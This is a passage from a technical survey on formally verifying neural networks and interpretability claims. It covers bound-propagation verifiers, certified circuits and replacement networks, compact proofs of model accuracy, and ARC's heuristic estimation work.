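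Deployed models have a maximum input length, which removes the undecidability but still leaves far too many inputs to test one by one. None of this shows that a particular model is hard to verify. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of models, and the hardness proofs rely on transformers built to encode polynomial equations or long computations. Training on brackets or text may never produce transformers like these. Equivalence of C-RASP programs is also undecidable, yet Kind 2 settled it for 15 of Jiang's 18 benchmarks, and the checks usually took less than a minute.

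## Certifying an explanation over a whole region of inputs

Jiang's team could prove that two programs agree on every string, but their proofs did not involve a trained network. Researchers who study circuits do test trained networks, but usually only on sampled inputs. Neural network verifiers work directly on trained weights and cover a continuous region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph. Researchers built these tools to check classifiers and controllers, and have recently started using them to check explanations.

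### From Reluplex to bound propagation

Early verifiers handled networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to handle ReLU. The solver looks for a counterexample that satisfies the linear equations, then repairs any neuron whose output isn't the ReLU of its input. If repairs to a neuron keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron outputs zero and one where it passes its input on. The method is sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. Katz's team applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each.

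Most current tools start with bound propagation, which is much cheaper but can give bounds that are too wide. A function of two neurons shows how to tighten them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose we want to prove that $f$ never exceeds 1.2. Plain intervals put the first term in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 2] and the proof fails. The upper limit of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 in the first term and at most 0 in the second.

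We can instead split the region at 0, where the second neuron switches on, and keep $x$ as a symbol. On the left half, $f(x) = x + 1$, which ranges from 0 to 1. On the right half, $f(x) = (x+1) - x = 1$. The true range is [0, 1], so the property holds. Splitting alone isn't enough, because plain intervals on the right half still give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2].

Another option is to enclose each neuron between two straight lines. Since $x+1$ is never negative here, the first neuron is exactly $x+1$. The second satisfies $\alpha x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so

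$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-\alpha)x$$

The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is $2 - \alpha$. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, but a slope of 1 gives the exact answer without any splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, chooses such slopes by gradient ascent. If the bounds still don't settle the property, it divides the region or splits a neuron into its two cases, computes new bounds for each part, and continues only with the parts that remain unproved. This is called branch and bound. NeuralSAT, another verifier, also uses a technique from SAT solvers, which record each impossible combination of cases to avoid exploring it again.

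### What current tools can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared these tools since 2020. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 contest, which had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 against 12 other tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark total at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

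The 2026 benchmarks range from the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex handled to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. They also include a vision transformer. A typical property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every small change to one image. A proof of local robustness for VGG-16 therefore covers only small changes to that image, and the network's size is weak evidence that a tool could verify a language model with as many weights.

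Rounding is also a problem for the judges of verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specified region, as long as they were within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

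### Why attention and normalization are hard

Splitting a ReLU neuron's input range at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on each part, but the exponential in softmax stays nonlinear however often its range is split, so splitting only reduces the approximation error. Verifiers can also fail to capture how the softmax weights depend on one another.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and each token's score can be anything from −1 to 1. Each softmax weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, the head's output is exactly 1, because the weights always add up to 1. A tool that bounds each weight separately doesn't use this constraint, so it can only show that the output lies between about 0.24 and 1.76.

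Normalization causes a similar problem because it divides a vector by its own spread. The vector $(a, -a)$ becomes $(1, -1)$ for every positive $a$. But if $a$ lies between 1 and 3, a tool that treats the numerator and denominator as unrelated computes a range of 1/3 to 3 for the first coordinate. If the spread could be close to zero, the upper bound would be very large.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN support transformers and can bound all of these operations, but the errors accumulate. Ladner and Althoff report that enclosing the updates of attention layers and MLPs in a language model often gives bounds too loose to establish anything meaningful about an explanation.

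### Proving that a circuit matches its model

To check a circuit, a verifier has to compare two networks, although most specifications describe only one. Hadad and colleagues get around this with a paired encoding. They copy the circuit, feed the same input to the copy and the full model, and place the two sets of outputs side by side. The verifier treats the pair as a single network and tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. (VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that the competition adopted in 2026, can refer to several networks directly.)

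Let $f_G$ be the model, $f_C$ the circuit, and $\bar C$ everything outside the circuit. A circuit is input-robust on a region $Z$ if it stays close to the model at every point while the excluded components keep fixed values $a$:

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \lvert f_C(z \mid \bar C = a) - f_G(z)\rvert \le \delta$$

This covers changes to the input, but the result may depend on the choice of $a$, which is often zero. Patching robustness instead keeps the input $x$ fixed and varies the excluded components over every combination of values $h_{\bar C}(z)$ that they take when the full model runs on some input in $Z$:

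$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \lvert f_C(x \mid \bar C = h_{\bar C}(z)) - f_G(x)\rvert \le \delta$$

For this, the paired network takes two inputs and has extra connections that copy the excluded activations from the full model into the circuit.

Hadad's team start with the whole model and go through its components one at a time, from the output backwards. They remove a component only if α,β-CROWN can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. All the networks they tested process images, and the largest has 72 components. The table gives the share of ordinary circuits that passed the verifier's check afterwards, and the average size and search time of the certified ones:

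| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Certified for input: size, time | Zero- / mean-patched circuits that are patching-robust | Certified for patching: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 19.2, 50 min | 46.4% / 33.3% | 65.6, 90 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8, 10 min | 58.0% / 55.7% | 17.0, 12 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 29.6, 17 min | 38.0% / 40.5% | 34.3, 48 min |
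| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8, 3 min | 57.1% / 63.3% | 5.4, 3 min |

(The MNIST network's layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, or 34 in total, although the paper's description of the network repeatedly gives 31.)

The certified circuits pass 100% of the time, but only because the search rejects any removal it can't certify. The failures of the ordinary circuits are more informative, because those circuits matched the model on the images the search used, yet most stopped matching somewhere in a small region around those images. Certified input-robust circuits needed only about one to three extra components on average. For patching on CIFAR-10, however, the certified circuit contains about 66 of the 72 filters, so it hardly simplifies the network.

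These guarantees are also narrow. Each region surrounds three images of the same class, and for MNIST each pixel can change by at most 0.01. When that limit was 0.05, the certified MNIST circuits grew to about 29 neurons. For the classifiers, the condition limits only how much the correct class's logit can change, which is at most 2 for MNIST, so a certified circuit could still choose a different digit from the model. In a separate test on MNIST, Hadad's team required the correct digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of ordinary circuits passed.

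The reported rates leave out cases where the verifier timed out, which made up 5% or less of cases for input robustness but 31% for patching on CIFAR-10. Depending on how those cases would have turned out, the true rate for zero-patched circuits could be from about 32% to 63%.

### How small a certified circuit is

A certified circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad's team used their six-part XOR network to distinguish four grades of minimality, and the stricter grades take more tests to establish. Each test needs much more computation here than in an ordinary search, because it requires a proof.

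The XOR network is difficult because adding a component can break a working circuit. The first component gives the right answer alone but not with the second. Hadad's team prove that if adding components never breaks a circuit, one pass of their search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit, which stops working if any one or more of its components are removed. They can ensure that adding components never breaks a circuit by requiring both input and patching robustness, with a patching region that contains the input region. Adding a component then only gives that component a value that patching could already have given it.

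The proof assumes that any values the components can take separately can also occur together. Real networks can easily violate this assumption. For example, if two neurons always compute the same number, each can be 0 or 1, but one can never be 0 while the other is 1.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad's team look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if the only blocking sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, component 2 alone is enough. On MNIST, they searched the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, which gave a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, their simpler search had already found a circuit of this size.

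### Certifying a replacement network

Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) apply verification to replacement networks for language models. They first measured how far the 20 strongest features could change when someone rewords the input. The overlap in the table is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym: worst layer | One synonym: average layer | Full rephrasing: worst layer | Full rephrasing: average layer |
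|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
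| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The paper's headline figures, a 73% fall in overlap for one synonym and a 95% fall for a full rephrasing, match the GPT-2 autoencoder, which is the worst case. In the worst layers of the other networks, the overlap still falls by 30 to 63% for one synonym and by 62 to 88% for a full rephrasing.

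But these figures describe boxes of activations, not actual sentences. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran many paraphrases through the model and recorded the activations for one target word. They drew a box around those activations from the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and searched it for the point that disturbed the features most. The box contains many combinations of values that perhaps no paraphrase would produce.

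Their main example has the same weakness. In a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, they replace "someone" with "somebody", and Gemma's four biology-related features disappear from the top eight. But they found the activation that removes these features by searching inside the box, so the example doesn't show that the substitution alone would fool a safety auditor.

To obtain a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff bound the difference between a component and its replacement. For layer $k$ and box $\mathcal{H}_k$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove

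$$\forall h \in \mathcal{H}_k:\quad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

where the norm is the largest error in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, $h$ itself takes the place of $\mathrm{MLP}_k(h)$.

Their verifier, CORA, represents a region as a zonotope, a centre plus a set of vectors that can each be scaled between −1 and 1. Because both networks use the same vectors for the input, errors that they share can cancel. In the two-neuron example, a standard zonotope gives the range [0, 1.5], which is tighter than plain intervals give but not exact. CORA repeats the proof with larger or smaller values of $\delta$ to find the smallest bound it can certify, while a separate attack looks for the largest error in the box. The true worst case lies between the largest error the attack finds and the smallest bound CORA certifies.

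For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified error is below 1, about as much as the model's own activations move when the input changes. The autoencoders at later layers are less faithful. Ladner and Althoff argue that this isn't just because the bounds are loose, since the errors they find with attacks also grow. The method also works on Llama's autoencoder, which has 131,072 features. At layer 1, the median worst-case error is between 0.055 and 0.225 after one synonym substitution, and between 0.187 and 1.935 after a full rephrasing. For nearly all features, the verifier can't determine whether they will be active after a full rephrasing.

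### What retraining improves

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This lowered the median certified bound by about 90%. They also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about $10^{779}$, but that is the same improvement compounded over 768 dimensions. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, about 14 per input instead of 74.

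Even so, the median bound was about 50, while a typical box extends only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. The certificate therefore allows reconstruction errors far larger than the differences between the activations it covers.

Few features are guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Suppose a feature's score before the activation function lies between 3 and 5 throughout the box. The feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 other features can reach a score of 3. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features meet this condition. The others may also stay, because the true overlap may be higher than the certified one.

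Some features should also change, since 21% of the single-word swaps changed GPT-2's own prediction. A useful follow-up would repeat the analysis using only paraphrases that leave the prediction the same, although the model's internal computation could still differ.

Ladner and Althoff say that, to the best of their knowledge, their results are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. The guarantees cover one replacement network at one layer, for a box around one sentence's activations. They don't show that a feature's label is right, or that the replacement network has a feature for everything that matters.

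### Whether verification can scale

Models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify whole today, as Hatfield-Dodds objects, but running time is not the main obstacle to verifying a single layer. Ladner and Althoff's checks took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Their method avoids building the largest intermediate matrices, which cuts the computation for GPT-2's autoencoder by a factor of about 32. Doubling both the model's width and the number of features would multiply the computation by about eight, which is manageable.

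Circuit discovery is a bigger problem, because the search has to decide on one component before moving to the next. If each decision took 45 seconds, the limit that Hadad's team set for most of their queries, a single pass over a million features would take about 520 days. Kaulen and colleagues describe an option in the verifier NNV that scales better to large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

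The harder problem is that bounds get looser as a region passes through more layers. If each of GPT-2's 12 blocks doubled the width of the box, the final box would be 4,096 times as wide as the first. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose verifying each block separately. The verifier would assume an input box for each block and compute an output box, which must fit inside the next block's input box. If every output box fits and every replacement network has a small enough error, the separate proofs combine into one about the whole model.

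Suppose the second block's proof assumes inputs between −1 and 1, but the bound on the first block's outputs extends to 1.1. The verifier could spend more time looking for a tighter bound, or it could widen the second block's box to include 1.1. Widening the box would mean redoing the second proof, and the second block's outputs might then fall outside the range assumed for the third. A developer could also retrain a block to make its outputs less sensitive, but the proof would then apply to the retrained model, not the original.

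At present, the blocks do not fit together. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from sampled activations, not from the proven output of the layer before it, and they estimate that the box at layer 6 is about five times too small. Their own results suggest that widening it would be costly. The table shows the median certified error of the layer-6 autoencoder when every coordinate can move by the same amount:

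| Maximum change per coordinate | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Making the region five times wider, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplies the retrained autoencoder's certified error by about 190. Retraining also worsens the bound for the smallest region, probably because it reduces accuracy on the original sentence.

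The published certificates also don't propagate a region through an attention layer, which the full plan would require. The plan reasonably answers the objection about size, since no single proof would have to cover the whole model, but it doesn't solve the problem of loose bounds. Certifying two consecutive GPT-2 blocks, including their attention layers, would test the plan much better than verifying single replacement networks in larger models.

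## Proving a model's accuracy from its mechanism

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check a network's behavior on a small region of inputs without using any account of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses a reverse-engineered mechanism to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The task is small enough that every answer can also be checked directly. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, so there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no normalization. Models trained with 151 random seeds had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

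### Attending to the largest number and copying it

A transformer this small has only three routes from its input to its logits. The query-key circuit determines how much attention each number gets, the output-value circuit determines what an attended number adds to the logits, and the direct path carries the last number straight to the output. Each route reduces to a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Leaving aside some small effects of position, the logit of answer $t$ for the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_4$ is

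$$\ell_t = D(x_4, t) + \sum_i w_i\, O(x_i, t), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{S(x_4,\,x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(x_4,\,x_j)}}$$

where $S$ is the table for the query-key circuit, $O$ for the output-value circuit and $D$ for the direct path.

The attention score $S$ hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.236 each time the attended number goes up by one, so each number gets $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times as much attention as the number just below it. In $O$, attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most, on average by about 21.7 more than any other logit. This pattern fails for numbers below about 7, but the failure only matters when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of cases. The entries of $D$ are small, around 2.5 in size.

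For the input 60, 12, 33, 20, nearly all the attention goes to 60 and the model copies it. The input 60, 59, 59, 59 is much harder. The 60 gets $3.44/(3.44+3)$, or 53%, of the attention, and the three 59s share the other 47%. With the average figures above, the logit for 60 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 59, and an unfavorable entry in $D$ could reverse that order. A proof has to show that this doesn't happen or count the input as a failure.

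### A program that never overstates accuracy

Each of the proofs has two parts. The first is a program $C$ that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a theorem, proved by hand, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any model $M'$ with this architecture:

$$\forall M':\quad C(M') \;\le\; \Pr_x\big[M'(x) = \max(x)\big]$$

Running $C$ on the trained weights then gives a guaranteed lower bound. The full proof consists of the theorem and a record of the run. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross's team measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

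The mechanism helped Gross's team design $C$, but the theorem holds even if the mechanism is wrong. If someone ran $C$ on a model that attended to small numbers instead of large ones, $C$ would return a low but still valid bound on its accuracy. Circuit researchers usually replace the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages, whereas these proofs use whatever values would lower accuracy most.

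### What each piece of understanding saves

The brute-force version of $C$ runs the model on every input. This takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy, but it uses no understanding of how the model works.

The cubic proof uses the separation into three routes. Let $m$ be the right answer and $t$ a wrong one. After multiplying the difference between their logits by the softmax denominator, each of the four numbers contributes a separate term:

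$$c(x_i) = e^{S(x_4,\,x_i)}\big[O(x_i,m) - O(x_i,t) + D(x_4,m) - D(x_4,t)\big]$$

The right answer beats $t$ exactly when these four terms add up to more than zero. For the input 60, 12, 33, 20, the sum is an average of two others:

$$\tfrac12\big[c(60) + 2c(12) + c(20)\big] + \tfrac12\big[c(60) + 2c(33) + c(20)\big]$$

If the model is right on 60, 12, 12, 20 and on 60, 33, 33, 20, both brackets are positive, so it must also be right on the original input. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, taking the worst order for each to account for position. This leaves on the order of $64^3$ cases instead of $64^4$. Each case also takes much less computation, because the program computes the tables once and then looks up entries instead of running the model. The total drops to $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer. The bound is also lower,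 at 95.31%, because the program rejects an input whenever one of the input's simplified versions fails, even if the model gets the input itself right.

The sub-cubic proof also uses what the team learned about attention. A number five below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum, so the program can assume the most harmful copying for all such numbers instead of checking each one. It also takes the worst contribution from the direct path without matching it to the other numbers in the input. These shortcuts reduce the number of operations by another factor of 16, to $2^{21}$, but they also lower the bound to 70.2%. The program rejects many inputs only because it combines bad cases that never occur together.

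Gross's team recovered part of that loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose a total is the sum of $10y$ and $10(1-y) \pm 1$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Its true minimum is 9. Minimizing the two parts separately gives $0 + (-1) = -1$, because it uses $y=0$ in the first part and $y=1$ in the second. Moving the average of the second part, $10(1-y)$, into the first makes the first part always 10 and leaves ±1 in the second, so the separate minima add up to 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic bound is only 34.9%.

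The remaining proofs replace some tables with simpler approximations. The table $S$ is very nearly a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and the strength of this pattern is about 600 times that of the next one. A program can therefore handle the main pattern exactly and bound the rest. "Unexplained dimensions" in the table below is the team's estimate of how many free numbers a proof leaves to be filled in from the weights:

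| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Simplified attention | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
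| Most aggressive simplification of both | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last three proofs take at least as much computation as the ordinary sub-cubic one. They still have to multiply out the whole output-value table, because the team never worked out how the model's weights implement copying.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Brute force treats the model as a black box, and its proof is as long as the list of inputs. A shorter proof has to use some fact about the weights that covers many inputs at once, and if that fact is wrong, the bound fails. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound are therefore, together, a plausible measure of how well someone understands the model. Unlike with the scores for circuits and feature labels, nobody can improve the result by choosing favourable examples.

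Gross and colleagues tested the idea with 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was usually tighter for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern, although in the clearest case this explained only about 41% of the variation. They also inferred from the proofs that the direct path depends very little on the last number, because the bound barely changed when they replaced every row of the path's table with the average row.

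But the measure also depends on skill at proving inequalities. The mean+diff trick doubled the sub-cubic bound without changing the rounded number of operations or unexplained dimensions. Someone who didn't know the trick would have concluded that the same explanation was half as good.

A more serious problem is that small unexplained errors can add up to a useless bound. Suppose a proof leaves 10,000 errors of size 0.001, each positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors will typically add up to about 0.1. But unless the proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10. Gross's team had this problem when they simplified the matrices that make up the attention table one by one, instead of the finished table. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial.

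As with bound propagation, this probably gets worse with depth. Gross's team suspect there is often no short explanation for why noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, someone could understand everything that matters about a large model and still be unable to prove much about its accuracy.

### Modular addition and permutations

The largest-of-four model has no MLP, the source of most of the difficulty in other models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analyzed the MLP of a small transformer that adds modulo 59. Like Nanda's network for addition modulo 113, this transformer represents numbers as angles on circles. Its attention is fixed, so it averages the two inputs, which gives half the required angle. The MLP then has to double the angle, and earlier researchers had checked that it does so only by running the model on every input.

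Yip's team found that the MLP's neurons approximate an integral. Write $\theta = k(a+b)/2$ for the half angle, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ sets the frequency. Then

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi)]\,\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi_i$ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The relevant part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit its error for any $a$, $b$ and $c$. One pass over the neurons therefore bounds the error for all inputs.

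The resulting bounds on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds are loose and apply to the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole model. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have obtained them with so little computation unless they understood what the neurons do. The explanation also doesn't fit every training run. It requires every neuron's input and output frequencies to match, which they did in 100 of 151 models.

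The averaging step multiplies the signal by $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is zero for some pairs of inputs. By working at this level of detail, Yip and colleagues also found that most neurons carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which earlier accounts had missed. This weaker signal favours the right answer exactly where the main signal is zero.

Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms to explain how such networks work. Wu's team found that the network represents a rearrangement by its effect on a small set of vectors, a structure both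 earlier teams had missed.

Their verifier takes the explanation as an untrusted hint and builds an idealized network that follows it exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, one run checks the idealized network on every pair. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the correct answer.

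On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks deviated from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors it requires. One of the older explanations, which groups rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Earlier patching tests had not exposed its gaps, and Wu's team got similar patching results on a network where they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold.

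The paper does not treat the 0% bound as a refutation of the coset explanation. The explanation does describe real patterns in the weights, and a better mathematician might get a useful bound from it. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound may only mean that the proof could be improved.

Researchers are still revising their accounts of these mechanisms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites a claim that networks with several architectures learn modular addition through the same algorithm, which resembles recovering a number from its remainders. Such a claim could eventually support a single proof strategy for many architectures.

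### Explanations that new evidence can overturn

Gross's team suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, had already reached that view. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, and that proving no relevant interaction exists is very hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, although hardly anyone doubts it.

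A heuristic explanation instead gives a best guess, based on the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relationship. For a digit of π, the best guess is that each value has a one in ten chance, and that guess would have to change if someone found a pattern. Circuit researchers already reason this way informally when they trace one curve detector to another and assume that no unknown neuron cancels the signal between them.

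Gabriel Wu, a visitor to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-four model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. According to ARC, its estimates come much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds do.

### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, we need another way to tell a good explanation from a convenient story. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds up two quantities in bits:

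$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The first counts the coincidences or free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. An event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

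ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. If we know nothing about the circuit, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Learning that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. It takes one bit to specify that the gate is an OR rather than an AND.

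The circuit has two halves that feed into a final OR gate. The NOT gates in one half correspond to those in the other, and wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. One half is therefore the negation of the other, so the circuit always outputs true, because either a statement or its negation must be true.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
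|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND also corresponds to an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row describes 15 correspondences between the halves, but without the pattern of ANDs and ORs, they raise the estimated chance of "true" only from the second row's 75% to about 78%. That estimate is reasonable given what we have noticed so far, but the real figure is 100%, and the next observation corrects the estimate. The last explanation is also a proof, although a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one.

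Surprise accounting measures length and accuracy in the same unit, which compact proofs can't do. It also handles memorized facts sensibly, because a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. But the total depends on what one treats as a single free choice, which is obvious for a gate that can only be AND or OR, but much less so for a feature in a language model.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

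In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well.

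The first substantial result concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs. A single neuron shows why this can be more efficient than sampling. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Averaging 10,000 random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

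In a wide network, each neuron adds up many weak signals, so its input is close to normally distributed. Wu's team describe each layer by its averages and covariances, plus higher-order corrections called cumulants, which are zero for a perfect normal distribution. They use the network's actual weights to compute these numbers for each layer from those of the previous layer, without running any inputs through the network.

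For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they proved that their best method reaches an average squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. They tested ReLU networks of width 256 and found that the method's advantage shrinks quickly with depth:

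| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger error once the method tracks fourth-order corrections |

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With $N$ samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events with a probability below $1/N$, because the samples will usually contain no such event. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that limit with a relative error under 30%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such estimates in training, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training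 it until that estimate is acceptably small.

That is still a long way off. The comparisons above count arithmetic operations, not running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its unoptimized code is often slower than sampling. When Wu's team used this method to train a small network to imitate another, the network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The centre has opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

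The main gap is in extending the method from random networks to trained ones. Training creates specific higher-order relationships between neurons, and the method would have to identify which of them to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each change to the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, offers trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as challenging tests for attempts to understand networks fully.

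### What an estimate gives up

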